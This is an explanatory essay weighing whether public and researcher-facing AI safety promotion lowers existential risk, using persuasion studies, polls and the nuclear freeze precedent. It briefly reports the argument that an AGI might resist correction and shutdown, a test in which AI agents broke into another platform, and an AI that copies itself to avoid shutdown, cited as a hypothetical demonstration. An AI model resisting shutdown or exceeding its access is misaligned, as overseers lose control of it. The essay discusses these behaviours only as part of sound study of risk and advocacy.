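# Does promoting AI safety reduce existential risk from AGI, and does debating the question delay the work?

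## What safety promotion is and the argument for it

Safety promotion is the effort to get people to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously and act on them, as distinct from doing safety research. Public-facing promotion uses books, videos, talks, campaigns and open letters to reach citizens, voters and the media. Researcher-facing promotion tries to change what the people who build AI work on or how they do it. Both ultimately aim to lower the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

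*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) sets out the argument that AGI could pose an existential risk. Whatever goal a system has, it will pursue that goal more successfully if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. A system with a badly specified goal and more than human ability might therefore resist correction, and its makers might be unable to override it. People disagree widely about how likely this is. Promoters of AI safety assume that the risk is real and that human choices can make it larger or smaller. Whether promotion helps is only a question if one accepts both assumptions.

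### Promotion and the work around it

Direct work is work that itself makes AI safer, such as technical safety research, drafting rules or testing models. One example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper that scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in June 2016. Olah (2016) announced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that the risks had already drawn a lot of public attention but that most of the discussion remained hypothetical and speculative. That attention was due in good part to promotion.

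Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people to do direct work. It overlaps with promotion, since nobody joins a field without first thinking it matters, but a fellowship for people who are already worried changes no minds. Lobbying for a particular bill is narrower, because the lobbyist asks a legislator to vote for a given text and may succeed without changing what anyone believes about extinction. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that demonstrators outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters called in October 2026 for a freeze on AI development and for Congress to regulate. This was promotion, because they were making a general demand to influence public opinion.

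One organisation can do several of these things at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research centre in California, does promotion when its president speaks at rallies. It also did direct work when it drafted an international agreement, published in May 2026 and modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

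Suppose a safety researcher gives a public talk on why AGI could be catastrophic and ends by inviting students to apply for a training programme. The talk is promotion for everyone whose view of the danger it changes, and field-building for the two or three students who apply. If those students were already worried, their applications count only as field-building. Measuring the two effects separately avoids counting the same student twice. Technical work can also serve two purposes. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky suggested that MIRI's research was meant both to be useful and to attract the right community of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered that he guessed so.

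Protest against AI includes more than safety promotion. On 20 October 2026, students at Florida A&M University joined a national walkout for a pause on new AI development. Their own concerns were surveillance and software that rejects job applicants, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. Such protests may well add to pressure for regulation, but their size is weak evidence that the participants have been persuaded of an existential risk.

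### Where the idea came from

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran it, wrote *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, a series of short posts that each proposed something donors could fund. Some covered research, outreach to young mathematicians and programmers, and strategy research, which is the study of which kinds of work would reduce the risk most. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, posted on 2 June 2012, proposed promoting safety to the people trying to build AGI.

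Muehlhauser had two methods in mind. The first was to talk with researchers and give them introductory papers on the basic arguments. He wanted to reach highly competent people close to the relevant work, and he named Josh Tenenbaum, Shane Legg and Henry Markram. Legg had co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years before. The second method was to learn from history. The institute was studying scientists who had dropped a line of research as dangerous, or had become activists because of it, hoping to learn what moves a scientist from concern to action. Joseph Rotblat, for example, resigned from the Manhattan Project before the end of the war. Paul Berg joined a self-imposed moratorium on recombinant DNA when nobody knew how dangerous the technique was. Michael Michaud resigned from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he worried about the safety of trying to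 make contact.

These cases establish that scientists sometimes change course out of concern for consequences. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because the institute looked for people who had acted and left out everyone who heard the same warnings and carried on. They also don't show that an outside campaign made the difference. Rotblat's case is also awkward for the argument, because the Manhattan Project finished the bomb without him.

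Muehlhauser's readers raised most of the points in the later debate within a few comments. One described the plan as "propaganda" to make competitors slow down, and asked whether there was any good reason to think it would work. This reader thought appealing directly to the public was the more obvious approach, because organisations listen to their customers more than to their competitors. Another wondered whether hostile public opinion would do much beyond driving the research underground or making researchers more guarded. A third wanted to win over and learn from a handful of the most sympathetic AI researchers instead of campaigning broadly, since those researchers could then say how to persuade the rest. Another warned that the institute's involvement would lead people to associate the whole concern with cranks. Nobody in the exchange had data on whether persuasion worked.

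Promotion has grown a great deal since, mostly in work aimed at the public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Burden thinks its publicity, which included praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, may have contributed to the surge of research and funding that followed. The *Timeline of AI safety*, a year-by-year chronicle, records an open letter on AI in 2015 and another in 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the second of which began a series of calls to pause AI development. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller according to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*. Street campaigns followed, with more than 300 people marching in London in February 2026 and hundreds in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Organisers of the October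 walkout expected more than 50 locations, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists established groups such as Public Citizen and National Nurses United as partners. In mid-November about 150 people gathered in San Francisco to demand a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence (AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities), with simultaneous rallies in some twenty cities. These campaigns are more widespread than large; the Paris march, for example, drew about a hundred people, La Nación reported.

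### The argument in six premises

Someone who wants to lower existential risk and has a dollar to spend could reason towards promotion like this:

1. Promotion changes beliefs. People who meet it come to take the danger more seriously than they otherwise would have, and stay that way.
2. Public concern changes policy, in ways that lower the risk.
3. Persuaded researchers change what they build, or how they build it.
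4. Promotion brings capable people into safety work.
5. The harms of promotion do not outweigh these gains.
6. The next dollar does more here than in direct work.

The argument concludes that the next dollar should go to promotion. Premises 1, 5 and 6 are all necessary. The conclusion fails if promotion does not change beliefs, does more harm than good, or does less good than direct work would have done with the same money. Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe separate ways for changed beliefs to lower risk, through law, the laboratories and the safety field. The argument needs only one of these to have a large enough effect, so it could still hold even if public concern never moves legislators.

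Some invented numbers show what this structure does to one's confidence. Give each of the three routes a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Now give each of the three indispensable premises a 70% chance. All three hold with probability 0.7³, about 34%, and the whole argument goes through with probability 0.34 × 0.66, or roughly 23%. Having several routes helps a good deal, and the premises with no substitute take most of the benefit back. Without premise 6, the figure is about 32%. This lower bar is the right one for a more modest claim, that promotion lowers existential risk on balance, which a person can accept while still thinking that research is the better buy. (Real premises will not be independent. A surge of public anger, say, could help the policy route and sour researchers on the whole subject.)

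Each route also assumes that changed behaviour will change the risk, a step that is easy to miss. Yudkowsky made this point in 2011 in the comments on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post that had proposed promoting a safety culture among AI researchers a year before Muehlhauser did. He argued that becoming concerned is easy but does not enable a researcher to build a safe system, which may need quite different methods from the ones the researcher knows. In his view, the best one could usually hope for is that the researcher quits and the next in line gets there a little later, so persuading academics would gain only a little time.

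Two replies in the same discussion seem to me worth considering alongside this objection because they distinguish between the routes. One commenter held that the main gain from convincing mainstream researchers was that some would start working on the safety problem, rather than that they would become more cautious. That gain is premise 4, which survives Yudkowsky's objection. The post's writer answered that a properly safety-conscious researcher would hand the project over to safety experts and use whatever safety research existed by then. That saves premise 3 only if somebody has done the research in the meantime, so the value of this kind of promotion depends on how much direct work other people fund.

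### A simple model of the effect

The premises can all hold and the effect still be tiny. To get at its size, one can multiply out the steps:

**net effect = people reached × share lastingly persuaded × share of those who act × risk reduced per person acting − expected harm**

"Lastingly persuaded" has to exclude people who would have come to the same view anyway, since the sum is supposed to give the difference the effort made. Risk and harm are both measured as probabilities.

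A hypothetical campaign reaches a million people. It lastingly persuades 1% of them, or 10,000, and 1% of those, or 100 people, act on it. If each lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred million, the campaign lowers it by one in a million. If the expected harm, perhaps from hardening opposition, is 0.2 in a million, the net gain is 0.8 in a million, and the campaign looks well worth running.

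Now suppose the planners overestimated each of the last three terms by a factor of two. Half as many people stay persuaded, those who do are half as likely to act, and each action does half as much good. The product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times smaller, or 0.125 in a million. Each mistake is understandable, and few surveys could detect it. The harm term is unchanged, so the net effect is now −0.075 in a million, and the campaign has made things slightly worse.

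Errors can also run the other way. If each of the three terms could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true product could be anywhere from an eighth of the estimate to eight times it, a 64-fold range. But there is some reason to expect the estimates to be too optimistic. The people who make them have usually been persuaded themselves, and many people who seek out a talk on AI risk needed little persuading.

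The 2011 post attempts such a calculation. It assumes that a single researcher, picked at random from the field, will have the key insight behind AGI, and that humanity will survive if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. It also assumes that a hundred good papers in the right journals, at $100,000 each, would convince 30% of the researchers who did not yet take safety seriously. If the risk from AI is 10%, $10 million would therefore reduce it by three percentage points, or a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar. The post gives the result as a little over two expected lives saved per dollar among the seven billion people then alive, but its inputs give 21.

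One commenter cut the estimate by a factor of about 10 because another researcher would probably have the same insight before the careful one could turn it into a safe system, and by another factor of 30 because most of the newly convinced would not be careful in a way that helped. The combined factor of 300 leaves about 0.07 lives per dollar, or one life for every $14, which would still be very cheap. A different reader asked where the 10% had come from and proposed 0.000001% as an equally unsupported alternative. That change alone makes the original figure ten million times smaller, at nearly half a million dollars per life. A commenter who had read the whole exchange concluded that a simple model by very smart people, already checked for errors, can still be off "by many orders of magnitude".

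I think the multiplication still has some use because it shows which numbers matter. Researchers can measure some of them, such as how many people a message persuades and whether the effect lasts. The risk reduced per person who acts is much harder to estimate, and an average hides most of the variation, because one head of a laboratory may count for more than a million sympathetic readers. Effects on policy are uneven too. A thousand extra letters to a legislature may do nothing, or may affect the outcome if they arrive in the week of a close vote.

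### The argument from duty

Another argument for promotion doesn't depend on this arithmetic. If people's lives are at risk, those who know of the danger should tell them, just as a doctor who finds an untreatable illness should still tell the patient. People may want to know for their own reasons. They may also be entitled to a say in whether others impose the risk on them. The organisers of the October 2026 walkout made a similar demand when they called for a pause until the public has more say in how the technology is used, WTXL reported.

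If the argument from duty is sound, it can justify promotion without showing that promotion works. A campaign could give every adult in a country an accurate account of the danger, yet cause no change in the law, in where researchers work or in the risk. The campaigners would have fully met their duty, though the campaign's net effect in the model would be zero at best. So a person can coherently support telling the public about AI risk while believing that it will achieve nothing, and evidence that campaigns fail to change policy does not refute this reason for campaigning.

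The duty is limited to telling people what one has good grounds to believe, including the uncertainty. It does not permit exaggeration, even when that would persuade more people. It probably gives way when the warning would itself endanger lives, as when a shout of "fire" starts a stampede, so one still has to ask whether promotion does harm. The duty also gives little guidance on how much to spend. Someone who has published a clear warning where people can find it may have met most of the obligation for a few thousand dollars, and the case for spending the next ten million on promotion has to rest on the six premises.

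## Does promotion change what people believe?

The first premise is that promotion makes people take the danger more seriously, and that the change lasts. "Taking it seriously" covers four outcomes that campaigners and researchers often treat as one. Awareness means having come across the idea that AI could be catastrophic. Agreement means accepting that idea, for instance by ticking "agree" in a survey or putting a high probability on extinction. Salience is how important a person considers the issue compared with others, such as housing or crime. Willingness to act means being ready to do something about it, such as phoning a legislator or changing jobs.

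Someone can have one of these without the others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running. So at least 57% agreed without knowing the name of a central argument for concern.

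Awareness is the easiest of the four to buy and to count. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI had drawn just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. Paying established creators evidently multiplies reach, in this case by about 200. But some viewers may have already agreed, or left after twenty seconds. View counts give the first number in the simple model above, people reached, but not the second, the share lastingly persuaded.

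### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

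The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and rated their confidence in that answer. They also said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, wording taken from a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. This last item measures agreement rather than salience, because respondents can call any number of things a global priority without ranking them. All the survey's other questions about risk also measure agreement, or the confidence behind it.

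The mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that the risk is a global priority went from 93% to 96%, with little room to go higher, though strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident in their risk estimate went from 17% to 28%. Most people, 61%, did not change their estimate at all. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The changes depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the arguments:

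| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The 12-point rise among relative newcomers comes from only nine people, and is about what one would see if each had moved up one answer option. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people and is not statistically significant. The median estimate rose by one answer option, from 50% to 70%. Because the median could only move in whole options, its rise looks much larger than the change in the mean.

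The survey had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have felt pressure to report more concern after an hour of hearing about the danger, although the polling was anonymous. The audience was also self-selected. Before the talk, its mean estimate was already about three times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose mean was 16.2% and median 5%. (The researchers' question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development.) Roughly half of the 180 or so people who attended are missing from the comparison, and they could have differed from the rest. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event. Those who had just learned a lot may have underrated what they knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

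Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the result doesn't show whether people "stay that way". Soares gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the study, and leads an organisation that campaigns on the issue, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work. The paper does, however, state most of these limitations and report that the experts moved in the unwelcome direction. It is reasonable to conclude that a talk can raise stated risk estimates for at least an hour among people who chose to come, mostly those who hadn't heard much of the argument.

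### Experiments with written messages

A cleaner test would give some people a text about AI risk and others an unrelated text, then compare the two groups immediately and again some weeks later. The message tests of 2025 and 2026 come close to this design but don't fully match it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them one of five reading packets. Four packets were neutral explanations of AI. The fifth, called "Doomsday", held excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Of the 100 people who got it, 97 passed a reading test. They came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.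 The data fit a change better than no change by Bayes factors of about 147,000 to 1 for societal impact and 37 to 1 for safety testing. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, so even a small change can produce a large Bayes factor.

The result for existential risk was weaker, with inconclusive evidence on whether the packet changed readers' answers about humans losing control of AI. The evidence suggested little or no change in whether readers held users or developers responsible for harm, or in their overall view of AI replacing human workers. The packet seems to have made people gloomier about AI in general without clearly shifting the belief that safety promoters most want to change.

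Hou and colleagues randomised who read what, but they compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier ones. They had included that packet to check that their survey could detect a change. They asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so some of that shift may be due to the questions. They did not survey the readers again later. In their main experiment, readers' views differed little whether the text described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", or in mechanical ones. For promoters, what a text claims about AI probably matters more than this choice of wording.

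Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of why AI systems might pursue harmful sub-goals, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which humans gradually lose control. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 21% said "much more". About 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

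These figures measure how people think a text has affected them. Wilson didn't ask for their views beforehand, and people who are asked whether a warning they just read raised their concern can easily guess the hoped-for answer. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family. Every participant read a warning, so there was no control group. Wilson also reports a "moderate" effect size of 0.228 for the shift in concern, but this figure measures how much the average results differed among the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people's minds. The difference among the texts was not statistically significant.

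A survey by the research group AI Impacts found much smaller changes in belief. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk and estimated the likelihood of existential catastrophe. When the arguments came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, they raised them slightly more often than not, by 1.3% on average. The answer format (text box, slider or buttons) also affected both their starting estimates and how much they changed them, so it is hard to conclude much from a difference of a point or two. The result with counterarguments matters for promotion because people who hear a warning about AI will usually hear someone dispute it later.

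*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on different themes with 1,063 respondents. It looked at what would mobilise people, which is closer to willingness to act than what the studies above measured. Messages about risks to jobs and to children did best, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaign can therefore win wide agreement about extinction but move few people to act. Campaigners who switch to jobs and children may get more action, but on a different problem.

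The messenger and the type of evidence may also matter. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to register their reaction as they listen. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The firm replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident and judged the effect "sizable". This suggests that a real incident can make a catastrophic risk more believable to listeners, but the comparison doesn't isolate the incident, because the firm also rewrote its messages between the rounds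 and more news had come out by the second.

### Long arguments among informed people

Months of argument do not necessarily move people further than a three-minute text does. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research organisation that studies prediction, has twice tested the effect of prolonged argument. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity over four months. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 were experts. FRI rewarded participants for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their view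 when they know that no result will soon show whether they were wrong.

Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation. They thought many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that the discussion had been too shallow to make up for it. FRI therefore ran a second, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, debated online and held one-on-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

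The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median went from 25% to 20%. The skeptics did not really move in either direction, since their mean fell slightly even as their median rose. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, because each could state the other's best arguments roughly as that group would have.

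The fall in the concerned group's estimates makes it harder to use risk estimates to measure persuasion. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. These people were no less worried about what an uncontrolled AI would do, but they thought others were starting to take the danger seriously, which is what promoters want. A survey that measures only the perceived probability of catastrophe could therefore record successful promotion as a loss of belief. The Harvard survey largely avoids this problem because its respondents were instructed to assume that AI companies proceed unimpeded.

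Part of the gap between the Harvard result and FRI's comes from who took part. FRI picked people because they disagreed strongly and could defend their positions, whereas Harvard's newcomers were uncertain. The newcomers' confidence rose more than any other group's, and the effect shrank steadily with familiarity. The tasks also differed, since Harvard's audience only had to tick a range minutes after the talk, while FRI's forecasters had to write down reasons that an opponent would examine.

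Novelty can't be the whole explanation, though. Some of the skeptics may have been fairly new to the subject when they entered the 2022 tournament, yet neither the tournament nor the reading, seminars and calls of 2023 persuaded them. The Harvard newcomers also started with much higher estimates than the skeptics. They were at around 50%, like everyone else in the room, so the talk pushed them further in a direction they already leaned. FRI's median skeptic began at 0.10%, and the group tended to doubt that long theoretical arguments were useful for forecasting. The two results are compatible if promotion mostly strengthens loosely held views and seldom changes considered ones.

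Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change the participants' minds. The skeptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. This fits with Engagious's report that its account of the Hugging Face incident was persuasive. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their own peers change position. A promoter facing a skeptical audience might therefore do better to publicise a good demonstration, or to win over one person the audience trusts, than to explain the theory again.

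There is some reason to think evidence could, in principle, help change people's minds. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed over what would happen and what would cause it, and events can provide evidence about both. They seldom disagreed about present facts or what was worth protecting. Across all topics, 76% of the guests' conclusions relied on at least one unstated step, so a listener may reject an argument over a premise that the speaker never thought to defend.

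### What happens outside AI

Studies of persuasion on other subjects give a rough idea of what to expect. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on election campaigning in the United States. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day did sometimes persuade voters when the effect was measured immediately, but the effect then faded. The AI studies also measure their effects immediately, so they closely resemble this exception. But most voters in a general election have a party to guide them and have heard plenty about both candidates, whereas many people have no settled view on AI and extinction.

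Health campaigns have a better record. When Leslie Snyder and colleagues pooled 48 American media campaigns in 2004, they found small short-term changes in behaviour. Campaigns did better when they came with enforcement, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt. Health campaigns also promote things people can do themselves. A member of the public who becomes worried about AGI has no equivalent of putting on a seat belt, so promoting AI safety may well have smaller effects on behaviour.

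Long debates between scholars in other fields have produced results closer to FRI's. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers academics who had worked on joint projects with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often developed a more detailed view of where it applied.

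Argument does sometimes change the minds of committed people. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on research in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with an AI system that answered their specific reasons with evidence. Their belief fell substantially, and the drop lasted. The effect also held when people thought they were talking to a human. Those conversations were tailored to each believer, which a book or a sponsored video cannot be. If the tailoring caused the effect, a question-and-answer session or a one-to-one conversation should persuade a larger share of the people it reaches than a broadcast does, but at a much higher cost per person.

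### What polls can and cannot tell us

Polls cover the general public rather than people who came to a talk or signed up for a study. Agreement with the CAIS statement was already high in 2023. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives 59% for American adults, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. Because these results differ by 10 to 30 points on the same statement, a difference between two polls by different organisations may not reflect a trend.

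Far fewer Americans worried about AI than agreed with the CAIS statement. In another 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, which Wilson quotes, 72% of American adults said they worried little or not at all about AI. If the samples are comparable, at least 31% of adults agreed with the statement but hardly worried about AI (59 + 72 − 100). Some of those who rejected the statement also thought other threats were more pressing. A campaign aimed at the American public may gain less from raising agreement further than from making people care more about what they already accept.

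Americans have become more concerned about AI since 2021, but Pew Research Center polling can't show whether promoting AI safety caused the change. Pew regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The jump coincided with the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and with the CAIS statement, but also with the months in which millions of people first used ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4 and newspapers began writing about chatbots every day. The poll also doesn't mention extinction, so many of those who answered "more concerned" may have been thinking about their jobs.

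The flat years that followed are just as hard to interpret. Public promotion grew over that period and concern did not. The promotion may have had no effect, or it may have kept concern from falling as people got used to the technology. Concern also affects promotion, since campaigners find it easier to raise money and get on television when the public is already worried. Organisers could measure a campaign's effect by showing advertisements in randomly chosen towns and, months later, asking people there and in other towns how AI ranks among the issues they care about.

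## Does public concern change law and policy?

If campaigns make people more worried about AI, that worry still has to influence lawmakers, and the laws they pass have to lower the risk. Polls showing rising concern don't establish that either has happened, since people can worry for years about something their government never acts on.

### How opinion could reach policy

The most familiar way public concern changes policy is through electoral pressure. A legislator who expects to lose votes over AI has a reason to act, whatever she privately thinks of the danger. This pressure depends more on how high a priority AI is for voters than on how many of them think it is dangerous, because voters seldom punish a politician over a low-priority issue.

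Campaigners can also try to persuade individual legislators. A few dozen convinced members can propose amendments and ask questions in parliament even if voters have barely heard of superintelligence, though they will usually need the support of the government or a majority to pass anything.

The political scientist John Kingdon described a slower route in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Experts and campaigners keep proposals in circulation for years with little result. Then a crisis or an election makes politicians receptive, and someone with a finished proposal presents it as the solution to the current problem. Kingdon called these openings policy windows, and they close quickly, which favours people who already have a draft. The theory is a reason for campaigners to persist through years of failure, but they can also use it to excuse a campaign that has no prospect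 of success, because such a campaign is hard to tell from one whose window hasn't opened yet.

The main reason to doubt that public concern changes policy is that organised interests often get their way when few voters are watching. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with what people of different incomes and the major interest groups wanted. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised groups wanted, the average citizen's wishes had almost no effect on what the government did.

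Omar Bashir pointed out that average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate, and his simulations suggested that the study's method underestimates the influence of ordinary citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the middle class and the rich disagreed on only about a tenth of the proposals. In those cases, the rich got what they wanted 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. These criticisms weaken the claim about the rich more than the claim about organised groups, and organised groups are probably more important on AI. The study also covered only questions that pollsters had chosen to ask, so public opinion may count for even less on obscure issues than the study suggests.

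### The nuclear freeze campaign

The American movement for a nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a mass campaign against a catastrophic technology. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already asking for a halt by the United States alone. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg thought most Americans would support a halt that applied to both sides. She and a colleague planned to win over the peace groups, then churches, unions and professional bodies, and then the general public, before taking the issue into elections.

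Supporters of a nuclear weapons freeze put it on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, earlier than planned, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it, and that June nearly a million people rallied for it in New York. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze that autumn, and it passed in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed, almost the same as in 1982.

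The campaign did not get a freeze. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won re-election easily. If the polls were roughly right, most of his voters can't have been against the idea, but they evidently cared more about other issues.

Arms policy did change in other ways. From April 1982 Reagan repeatedly said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 to cut their long-range arsenals. Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to the movement.

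Wittner credits the antinuclear movement with a great deal of influence, and his best evidence comes from officials. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told him that the White House had seen the nuclear freeze campaign as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons and possibly to the 1984 election. In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Reagan himself was thus linking public pressure to a change of policy. Wittner also argues that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, took many of his ideas from Western peace campaigners, and quotes Gorbachev saying much the same.

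Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The arms build-up continued despite the protests, and Reagan's 1981 plan raised annual defence spending from $162 billion to $343 billion within five years. Reagan had already favoured abolishing atomic weapons in 1945, so his later enthusiasm for disarmament need not have come from the protests. There was also a recession, in which unemployment rose from 7.2% to 10.8% in two years, and some of the support for the freeze was probably anger that money was going to missiles while social programmes were being cut. The movement was already losing force by 1984, several years before the major treaties.

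Timing complicates Wittner's case too. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on missiles in Europe in November 1981, before the freeze had become a mass movement in the United States. *Nuclear Arms Control*, a New Leader article of the time, noted that the pressure for those talks came largely from Europe. Wittner's own *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes West European leaders pressing Washington in early 1981 to negotiate. Protest may well have helped bring about the talks, but the protesters were mostly voters in other countries.

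Peterson and Wittner disagree partly about what counts as success. Peterson judges the movement by whether it stopped the build-up, as it set out to do, while Wittner gives more weight to Reagan's change of tone and the later treaties. Peterson also notes that former members wrote much of the movement's history, while Reagan's historians tend to play down the political threat it posed. There is strong evidence that the White House took the freeze seriously, but much less that the treaties would have failed without it, since they also depended on a Soviet leader who wanted them. Pressure also produced responses the campaigners disliked. In Peterson's account, the White House's counterattack on the freeze culminated in the March 1983 announcement of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences.

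The nuclear freeze campaign had a simple demand, 72% support, the backing of major churches and almost a million people in the street, but it did not win a freeze. That is discouraging for AI campaigners, whose largest marches so far have drawn hundreds of people.

### What the public statements achieved

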